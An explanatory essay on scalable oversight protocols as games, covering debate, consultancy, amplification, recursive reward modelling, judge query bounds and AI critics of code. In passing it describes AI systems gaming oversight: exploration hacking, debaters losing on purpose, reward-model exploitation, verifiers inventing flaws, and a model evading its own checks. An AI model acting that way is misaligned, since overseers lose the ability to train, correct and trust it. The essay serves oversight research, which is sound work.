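# Scalable oversight protocols as games, and the probability that they succeed

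## What scalable oversight is, and the game theory it uses

Scalable oversight is a group of methods by which a weaker judge, usually a person but sometimes a smaller, trusted AI model, supervises a more capable AI system. The methods are meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This works when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Otherwise, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily becoming truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues noted in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

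The usual remedy is to give the judge help from other AI systems, even though she has no particular reason to trust them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as a search for training protocols that use AI systems' growing abilities to help people give those systems accurate feedback. A protocol is a set of game rules that specify who moves when, what they may say, and how their statements determine the result. Once researchers have written down the rules, they can ask how likely the correct answer is to win.

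### How a judge can reward work she cannot check

Suppose an AI system has written a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) that runs to thousands of lines. An expert could review it line by line, but could hardly do so for every change the system writes during training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. A second AI system reviews the code and tries to point out flaws. It claims, for example, that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system traces the function through on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and says the library doesn't behave as stated. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version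 from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number and decide who wins.

She never judges the change as a whole. If the reviewer wins, she learns that the coding system's defence rested on a false statement. A win for the coding system is weaker evidence. It means that this reviewer could not prove its objection, which is evidence that the code is sound only to the extent that a capable reviewer would have found a real fault if one existed.

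*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal for debate, states the condition as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The board game Go is a favorable case because a beginner who cannot judge a single move by a superhuman program can let two copies of the program play the game out and then count the score. The condition can fail when an argument has a flaw that both systems know exists but neither can locate, and much of the later theory is about this problem.

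### Four kinds of protocol

In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A debater who changes her answer halfway loses. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. The debate therefore follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play this is enough to settle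 problems far beyond what the judge could settle alone.

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues devised it as a baseline to measure what the opponent adds. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where one person faces one unreliable expert. Kenton and colleagues also ran "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

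Iterated amplification starts from a person who can answer only fairly easy questions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei have this person split a hard question into sub-questions, give them to several copies of the current model, and combine the answers. The model then learns to produce the team's answer by itself. As the model improves, so does the team, giving the model better answers to learn from. The researchers tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, and needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples. The paper acknowledges that the experiment could not show whether people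 can split up messy real questions. The main difference from debate is that the copies have no side to defend.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar recursion to evaluation. A reward model is a network that learns from a user's feedback how to score behaviour, and an agent then trains to get high scores. The user first trains an agent on a task she can evaluate unaided. That agent helps her evaluate another agent on a harder task, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the character development. The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It also assumes that the helpers together cover everything that matters, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.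 The method is itself a game between an agent that proposes work and an agent that comments on it.

### Players, histories and payoffs

*An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) defines a game played in turns by four components: the players, the terminal histories, a function that determines whose turn it is, and the players' preferences. A history is the sequence of moves so far, and it is terminal if it ends the game. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses a small example in which a newcomer to a market chooses In or Out and, after In, the established firm chooses Fight or Cooperate. This game has five histories: the empty history before anybody has moved, (In), and the terminal histories (Out), (In, Fight) and (In, Cooperate). Each terminal history gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player. Staying out gives the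 newcomer 1 and the established firm 5, a fight gives each of them 0, and cooperation gives each 2.

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or a probability for each possible move, after every history where it is that player's turn. The established firm's strategy has to cover the case where the newcomer enters, even if the newcomer stays out. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

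A debate fits this description. The players are Alice, who makes and defends a claim, and Bob, who challenges it. A move is a message, and a terminal history is the full transcript. The formal models treat the judge as part of the rules, a procedure that turns a transcript into payoffs, rather than as a third player with aims of her own. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, this procedure returns a number V between −1 and 1, and Alice receives V while Bob receives −V. A game whose payoffs always add up to zero is called a zero-sum game. Alice and Bob have no common interest in fooling the judge, because whatever one of them gains the other loses. In the market game, by contrast, both firms prefer cooperation to a fight.

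### Dominant strategies, Nash equilibria and commitment

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular strategy of the other player. Three ideas build on it, and *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses a payoff table that shows how they differ. One player chooses the row (U or D), the other chooses the column (L or R), and the row player's payoff is listed first.

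| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. The row player's dominant strategy is U, which yields 1 rather than D's 0 if the column player picks L, and 3 rather than 2 if the column player picks R. The column player has no dominant strategy, because L is better if the row player picks U and R is better if the row player picks D.

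A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The only one here is (U, L), which gives each player a payoff of 1. In every other cell, at least one player would gain by switching strategies.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and chooses the best reply. If the row player leads with U, the reply is L and she gets 1. If she leads with D, the reply is R and she gets 2. So she commits to D, even though it gives her less than U in either column, because her commitment changes the other player's reply. Announcing D without a binding commitment would fail, since the column player would expect her to switch back to U. She does better if she can commit to probabilities. If she plays U with probability 49% and D with probability 51%, the column player expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, and chooses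 R. The leader then expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

Debates are zero-sum, and in two-player zero-sum games most of this difference goes away. Conitzer points out that the leader's best commitment is then also a Nash strategy, provided she can commit to any probabilities. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Both can secure an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. But a leader who has to commit to a single face gets −1, as *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes, because the follower picks the face that beats it. According to *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024), the minimax theorem, which makes it irrelevant who commits first in a zero-sum game, no longer holds when leaders can mix only a limited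 number of moves. Debaters are similarly limited to strategies that a system of a given size can carry out, so it can matter a good deal who commits first.

In the 2026 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice leads. For each Alice there is a Bob who keeps her in check, but their method builds him by playing that Alice repeatedly against herself, so a different Alice may need a different Bob. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a protocol in which honest play is dominant for both debaters, so the same honest Bob does well against every Alice. They argue that this makes training much more stable, which seems right because a Bob who fits only one Alice has to adapt each time training changes her.

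### The judge, the oracle and two guarantees

The judge in these models can do a modest amount of routine checking and consult human opinion. The models represent human opinion as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to one question at a time. In the simplest models, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also allows a random oracle, which answers yes to a given question with a fixed probability, independently each time.

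The debaters and the judge may all consult the oracle. When the judge does so during training, a person has to answer, whereas a debater predicts what a person would answer from what it has already learned. The number of queries the judge makes therefore measures the human labour required, and a good protocol keeps it small however much computing the debaters do.

The oracle also determines what "correct" means. The correct answer to a hard question is the one that a complete examination would reach, with human judgement at every step that calls for it, however long that takes. Any systematic human error in those steps becomes part of this definition, so a guarantee of correctness in this sense does not protect against it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to take this problem seriously. People favour evidence for what they already believe and tend to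 defer to machines, and someone whose job is to evaluate an AI system may well start out assuming it is competent.

Two numbers measure how well a protocol separates true claims from false ones. Completeness, c, is the minimum probability that the judge accepts a true claim when Alice is honest, whatever Bob does. Soundness, s, is the maximum probability that the judge accepts a false claim when Bob is honest, whatever Alice does. The 2023 definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the judge accepts a true claim at least 90% of the time and a false one at most 20% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. Some protocols use payoffs instead of probabilities, so that an honest Alice earns at least a certain amount on average and a dishonest one earns less.

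Each guarantee assumes that one of the players is honest and competent. If the claim is false and Bob is lazy or loses on purpose, the soundness guarantee doesn't apply, and the judge might accept the claim.

### Three things "success" can mean

Oversight succeeds in the weakest sense if the correct side can win. In the pull request example, some sequence of objections leads from the faulty function down to the library version, and a reviewer who made those objections would win, but an actual reviewer might not think of them.

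A stronger sense is that the correct side wins with high probability. This depends on how the two sides actually play and on any randomness in the judge's answers. For example, the reviewer might find the mismatch in 95 of 100 such cases, and the judge might occasionally misread the version number.

Developers ultimately want training to produce players who give correct answers, so that the coding system stops submitting faulty code. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard, a protocol succeeds if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of its game. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the guarantees of debate theory apply only once the debaters have converged in training.

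*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates four claims that a developer relying on debate would have to establish: training came close to an equilibrium, a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes, the error rate stays low during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Game theory mostly helps with the second claim. It cannot rule out exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them.

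## Debate as a game tree

The oldest argument that equilibrium play in debate leads to correct answers is a theorem about perfect play in the 2018 game. Irving and colleagues write each debate as a question q, two answers a₀ and a₁, and n alternating statements, s₀ to sₙ₋₁. The rules allow the two debaters to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a system can answer without making the statements, because it was already rewarded for answers it can defend.

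The theorem concerns a simpler version with a yes-or-no question, where Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The judge outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. All possible debates about the question form a tree. Each branch is a statement, and each leaf is a finished transcript with the judge's verdict.

### The value of a position

Backward induction works out who wins under perfect play by starting at the leaves. The value of a leaf is its verdict. Where it is Bob's turn, the value is the lowest among the positions he can move to, and where it is Alice's turn, the highest. Suppose Alice can open with x₁ or x₂, and Bob can reply with y₁ or y₂:

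| | Bob replies y₁ | Bob replies y₂ | Value after Alice's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice says x₁** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice says x₂** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice says x₁, Bob replies y₂ and wins, so x₁ is worth 0 to her. If she says x₂, Bob loses with either reply, so x₂ is worth 1. Alice therefore says x₂, and the value of the whole tree is 1.

If the bottom row is changed to 0 and 1, Bob has a winning reply to each statement (y₂ to x₁, and y₁ to x₂), so the tree's value drops to 0 even though half the leaves still favour Alice. The value also depends on the order of play. If Bob had to speak first, Alice would win by answering y₁ with x₁ and y₂ with x₂.

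With ten possible statements at each of ten turns, the tree contains ten billion transcripts, and the judge reads only one. A value of 1 means Alice can force a win, and a value of 0 means Bob can. The judge's verdict therefore still matches the value of the tree unless the debater who can force a win makes a mistake.

Some game trees are deeper than the debate is long. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question cannot be settled in the time available. If the limit is 100 moves, Alice makes this claim and then tries to last 100 moves, while Bob tries to refute it by winning sooner. The judge has to reward justified claims of ignorance, but not so freely that claiming ignorance becomes the best answer to every question.

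### From turns to quantifiers

Alice wins the two-move game if there is a statement x for which the judge says yes whatever reply y Bob gives. In logical notation this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where H is the judge's procedure. "There exists" (∃) corresponds to Alice choosing the move with the highest value, and "for every" (∀) to Bob choosing the move with the lowest. A longer debate adds more alternating quantifiers.

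Complexity theory already classifies problems this way. If the judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, she can answer the questions in the class P on her own. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also answer the questions in NP, where a yes has a proof that is quick to check. An example is whether some route visits every city within a given distance. If Bob may reply, she reaches a class called Σ₂P, which includes questions of the form "is there a plan that works whatever goes wrong?" Each further statement moves her up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, she reaches PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

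### Why perfect debate decides exactly PSPACE

Proving that debate with such a judge can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE takes two arguments. The first shows that it can solve no problems outside PSPACE. A computer can evaluate the tree by following one branch down to a leaf, running the judge's procedure there, then stepping back and trying the next reply in the same memory. It stores only the current path and the best value so far at each position along it, so the memory stays polynomial even though the search may take exponentially long.

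The other argument shows that every question in PSPACE has a suitable debate. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the upper range again. She now claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15, which the judge finds is divisible by 3, so she loses.

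The judge only checked that each pair of numbers added up and then tested a single number. Alice could not avoid a false claim at any split, because if a total is false and the parts add up to it, at least one part is false. If she had said six, she could have told the truth at every split, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The debate needs four splits for 16 numbers and n splits for 2ⁿ numbers.

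The same halving works for any deterministic computation with limited memory. Suppose the complete state of a machine fits into 300 bits. It then has at most 2³⁰⁰ different states. A run that ends never repeats a state, so it lasts at most 2³⁰⁰ steps, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Alice claims that the run ends in yes, and the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the machine's state halfway through the run.
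2. Bob says which half he disputes.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which takes 300 rounds.
4. The judge checks that step against the machine's rules.

If the original claim is true, Alice writes the true midpoint each time, both halves are true, and the last step passes. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she writes. Bob picks a false half each time, so the last step fails. The number of rounds equals the number of bits in the state, so a machine with polynomial memory needs only a polynomially long debate.

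Iterated amplification also reaches PSPACE, because PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. But Irving and colleagues point out that debate can be much shallower. If the judge can compare two holiday destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of any number, since Alice names one and Bob only has to name a better one if it exists. Amplification has to combine comparisons in a tree, which is ten levels deep for 1,024 destinations.

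The mathematics is much older than its use in AI safety. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that an "alternating" machine running in polynomial time can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory, a class called PSPACE. The steps of an alternating machine switch between requiring that some continuation succeed and requiring that every continuation succeed. Feige and Kilian studied a stronger game in 1997, in which two competing provers send messages to a referee without seeing everything the other sends. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, one simultaneous message from each prover is enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many turns give EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Hidden messages add power because a lying prover cannot adapt its answers to messages it has not seen.

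### What the theorem leans on

Perfect play can require an infeasible amount of computation from the honest debater. In the 300-bit example, Alice opens by stating what a machine will be doing after 2²⁹⁹ steps, which no physical computer could find out by running the machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and designed protocols that require less of the honest debater. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, or even in NP, in the worst case. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come mostly from what it has learned about the cases that arise in practice. They add that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it.

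The judge must also be correct and deterministic. In the table above, changing one verdict in the bottom row from 1 to 0 changes the value of the whole tree. Halving fails if the steps involve chance, because Alice could choose the random outcomes herself so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for such cases. They also call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since people do not judge arguments by running a fixed procedure.

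The theorem's usefulness also depends on an unproven mathematical assumption, that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time judge could answer every PSPACE question unaided, and the theorem would be true but of little use. Most researchers believe they differ. Because NP lies between the two, a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, explains that this result does not by itself prove P ≠ NP. It also reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

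### How little the judge has to read

Even a debate of polynomial length could be too long for a human judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob debating a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. If Bob defends that lemma, she cannot switch to an earlier one, because she has already said that this is the first mistake. The judge can therefore concentrate on one inference.

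*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays perfectly. The transcript can be any length.

A judge working alone has to read all of a million-bit string to tell whether it contains an odd number of ones. In a debate, Alice says the number is even and writes a running record of whether the count so far is odd or even. Bob points to an entry that does not follow from the one before, or to the last entry if it is "odd". The location he gives is 20 bits long, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge reads the location, the entry, the one before it and the input bit between them, which is 23 bits in total.

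The general bound has the same form. If a circuit of s two-input gates computes the function, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names a faulty one, and the judge reads that gate's name, its output and its two inputs. A second bound, d + 1 bits for a circuit d layers deep, uses the circuit itself as the game tree. Alice and Bob take turns choosing which wire to follow down through the AND and OR gates, and the judge reads their d choices and the input bit they reach. For a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers, the two bounds are 23 and 1,001 bits.

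The judge cannot do much better than this. Each bit she reads determines where she looks next, so there is one possible place for the first query, two for the second, and four for the third. With ℓ queries, she could look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, these places must include all n, so ℓ must exceed log₂ n. The odd-or-even question therefore needs at least 20 queries, and the protocol uses 23. A judge who may flip coins and err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries. These bounds are consistent with *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), which showed that a judge who flips coins can decide any PSPACE question from a constant number of bits of the debate. That constant does not include the bits she reads from the input.

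Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that a judge who makes a number of queries proportional to log n can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input length. To show that so few queries are enough for every function in this class, they have the debaters argue about the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the polynomial-time judge would have taken, Bob names a wrong one, and the real judge checks only that step. In the other direction, a judge who makes so few queries can look at only polynomially many places in the transcript, so the debaters can drop the rest, and her whole plan of queries fits into the advice string.

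Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem. Their theorem does not give that figure in general, because the number of queries is proportional to log n, with a multiplier that depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. The bound is 23 queries for a circuit of about n gates and 63 for one of n³ gates. That is still very few, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists limited debaters and human value judgements as open problems. The number of queries is also a poor measure of human effort, since checking one inference in a legal argument may be much harder than checking one gate.

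It will be hard to find out whether any efficiently computable function needs noticeably more than log₂ n queries. A proof that some problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates, and the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n. In late 2026 OpenAI proved a much stronger lower bound for multiplying matrices, but only for circuits that do arithmetic. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), there is no such proof for Boolean circuits, the kind that matters here.

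### When the human is a player

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes the human one of two players rather than part of the rules. At each step, a trained AI system proposes an action and chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In every other case the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot override an AI that plays.

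In one of their experiments both players lose 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 whenever the AI asks and 0.1 whenever the human oversees. Suppose a proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe and the human's correction is always safe. For a single step, the expected payoff to each player is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −5 | −5.1 |
| **AI asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

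Asking and overseeing is by far the best combination, and it is a Nash equilibrium. Playing and trusting is also a Nash equilibrium, since either player who switches alone loses 0.1 and prevents nothing. We cannot use backward induction to choose between the two, because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Overman and Bayati prove that, with shared payoffs, a safe policy with the least possible oversight is stable against any change by one player that keeps it safe. This does not guarantee that the players will learn such a policy, but they did in Overman and Bayati's experiment, a grid with patches of lava, where the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training.

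They also prove that if an AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the switch cannot harm the human. The proof requires a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. It also requires that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the AI gains from the switch, the potential rises, and the human's payoff rises at least as much. This guarantee is local and does not rule out a better outcome for both players. In the table, an AI facing a trusting human gains 0.1 by switching from asking to playing, and so does the human, but both end up 4.8 points worse off than if they had coordinated on oversight.

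## Recursive reward modelling as a game of proposals and criticisms

In recursive reward modelling, each agent the human has trained helps her evaluate the next. Leike and colleagues write A₁ for the agent she trains unaided and Aₖ for the one she trains with help from Aₖ₋₁. Aₖ₋₁ might summarise a long output, interpret Aₖ's internal workings, or solve a sub-problem she gives it.

Leike and colleagues give as one example an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its helper reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately, which is much easier than writing the paper. They concede that evaluation is not always easier than production. Checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Asking the agent to explain its answer usually makes evaluation easier again, because checking an explanation is typically easier than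 finding one.

The human must keep giving feedback even after the reward model looks good. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which a new agent was trained against a frozen reward model. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

### Two moves, then three

In the simplest version of the game, one agent proposes a plan x, another names its worst weakness y, and the human rules on the pair, with φ(x, y) = 1 if the plan passes. The proposer can win if ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that some plan passes whatever the criticism. A two-statement debate has the same formula, and backward induction gives the value of both games.

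For example, an agent plans to move a hospital's patient records to a new database over a weekend. The critic objects that the plan has no step for returning to the old database if the transfer fails. If the human looks for such a step and finds none, she can reject the plan without understanding the rest of it.

With three levels, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). A₃ proposes the plan, A₂ criticises it, and A₁ comments on the criticism, perhaps by pointing to a page where the plan keeps the old database running for a month. The formula puts A₁ on the proposer's side, but A₁ is trained to help the human evaluate A₂, so it should also confirm criticisms that are right.

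The agents train in the reverse of the order in which they play, because the human needs A₁'s help to judge A₂. A₁ therefore has to learn to assess criticisms before A₂ has learned to write good ones. Leike and colleagues suggest that it may work better to train all the agents together, so that each practises on the right kind of case. The agents may even be copies of one model.

| | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
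|---|---|---|
| **What the protocol splits up** | The argument for an answer, along a single line | The evaluation of a piece of work, aspect by aspect |
| **Who moves** | Two debaters, in turn | A proposer, then helpers with narrower tasks |
| **Where the human enters** | She judges the finished transcript | She rates both the work and the help, at every level |
| **Payoffs** | One debater's gain is the other's loss | Each agent has its own reward, so a critic can earn a high one by reporting that a plan is sound |

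As in debate, each further level adds a quantifier. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, argue that recursive reward modelling can go beyond the PSPACE of ordinary debate and reach the exponential-time class EXP if the human checks the model's answers against each other. To learn how a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends, she asks the model for the machine's state at the last step. During training, she scores each answer about step i by asking the same model about step i − 1 and checking that one state follows from the other. The questions stay short because a step's number takes only about n binary digits to write. She knows the starting state, so a model whose answers pass every check must be right about the last step.

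The proof depends heavily on its assumption that the model is perfectly trained. A model that is wrong about step 10 and consistent from there on is penalised on only one question out of 2ⁿ, but its final answer may be wrong. A commenter on the first post also objected, as critics of the debate theorem do, that no physical machine could play such an optimal strategy. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as convergence proofs are useful for learning algorithms that never fully converge.

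### The chance that a flawed plan passes

Real critics miss some flaws, and humans don't always recognise the flaws that critics name. Let c be the probability that the critic finds a real flaw (earlier, c denoted completeness), and r the probability that the human recognises the flaw once the critic has named it. The human rejects the plan for that flaw with probability cr, so the flawed plan passes with probability 1 − cr. If c = 0.8 and r = 0.7, it passes with probability 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

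If a helper explains the criticisms to her and corrects two thirds of her misjudgements, r rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the flawed plan passes with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. No amount of help with reading criticisms can bring this below 0.2, because the critic doesn't mention the flaw in a fifth of cases.

Multiplying c by r is exact if r refers only to flaws that the critic found. Measuring the two separately and then multiplying them assumes independence, which can make the product too high or too low. Suppose half of all flaws are simple and half subtle, and the human recognises 90% of the simple ones and 50% of the subtle ones, so r averages 0.7. If the critic finds every simple flaw and 60% of the subtle ones, c is 0.8, and assuming independence gives a 0.44 probability that a flawed plan passes. The actual probability is 0.40, because the critic mostly finds flaws the human can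 understand. If the critic instead finds every subtle flaw and 60% of the simple ones, c is still 0.8, but the actual probability is 0.48.

A second critic with the same abilities would reduce 0.44 to about 0.19 if the two reviews were independent. But two copies of one model probably miss many of the same problems, in which case the second review adds much less.

### False alarms

A critic can also lead the human to reject a sound plan. If the critic raises a spurious criticism with probability f, and the human accepts that criticism with probability g, the human rejects the plan with probability fg. With f = 0.5 and g = 0.2, that probability is 0.1.

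If 30 of 100 plans are flawed, about 13 flawed plans and 63 sound ones pass without the helper, so 17% of the accepted plans are flawed. With the helper, about 8 flawed plans pass and the share falls to 12%, assuming the helper does not change g. If it instead makes every criticism more convincing, g might double to 0.4. Then 14 sound plans fail instead of 7, and 13% of the accepted plans are flawed. A good helper therefore has to widen the gap between r and g, not just raise r.

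The critic's payoff affects f. In the zero-sum version, the critic wins whenever the plan fails and gains nothing by staying silent, so it should always object to something, and f goes to 1. Penalising rejected criticisms changes this. If an accepted criticism earns 1, a rejected one loses 1 and silence earns 0, the critic should object only when it thinks the human is more likely than not to agree. With g = 0.2, it would not object to sound plans, but it would also keep quiet about a real flaw that the human is unlikely to recognise.

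McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a critic model, CriticGPT, on human ratings of its criticisms. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real problems but also more imaginary ones. Contractors who worked from the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. They often deleted the critic's comments, much as the judge in the game rejects a bad criticism.

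By late 2025 OpenAI was running an automated reviewer on more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, value a criticism as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. The reviewer's designers accept that it misses some bugs so that developers will keep reading its comments. During training they prefer an over-sensitive critic, because false alarms don't make anyone lose patience there. The best balance between the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f therefore differs between training and use.

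The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These are only rough measures of correctness, since an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Trębacz and colleagues also note that the coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and that they watch for signs of the model learning to evade its own checks, the situation in which the independence assumption is least safe.

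### Criticising the criticism

If judging work is easier than producing it, judging a criticism may be easier than writing one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others saw two of these answers, with the reasoning, and wrote a critique that included their own answer. The next group compared two critiques, and a further group compared two critiques of critiques. The main difference from debate is that nobody had a side to defend, so a judge could reject both views.

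On 64 mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. The rise from 91% to 94% is a difference of two questions. Much of the overall gain comes from the extra work. A third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers got 86%. The advantage over voting was larger on an English reading test, where the third level got 67% and the vote 57%.

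The results were less regular when language models wrote everything except the last critique. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone answered 44% correctly and a 72-billion-parameter model answered 63%. People who judged the model's answers reached 69%, those who judged its critiques 70%, and those who judged its critiques of critiques 66%. This third level did worse than the second in three of the four combinations of model and test. The models were also poor at criticising themselves. When both answers it was given were wrong, one model found the right answer 14% of the time and another 1%. These models were small even by 2025 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how a shared mistake can go uncorrected through several rounds of review.

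Criticisms also need checking because a critic can reach the right verdict for a made-up reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a model, called the verifier, to grade mathematical proofs. Experts gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier had to list the proof's problems and predict the score, and its reward was 1 minus the error in the prediction. A verifier that correctly predicted a score of 0 but cited a gap that did not exist still earned the full reward.

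They added a meta-verifier, which they trained on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the problems in a report exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score with invented reasons now earns nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But some of this increase may come from reports that earn higher ratings without being better.

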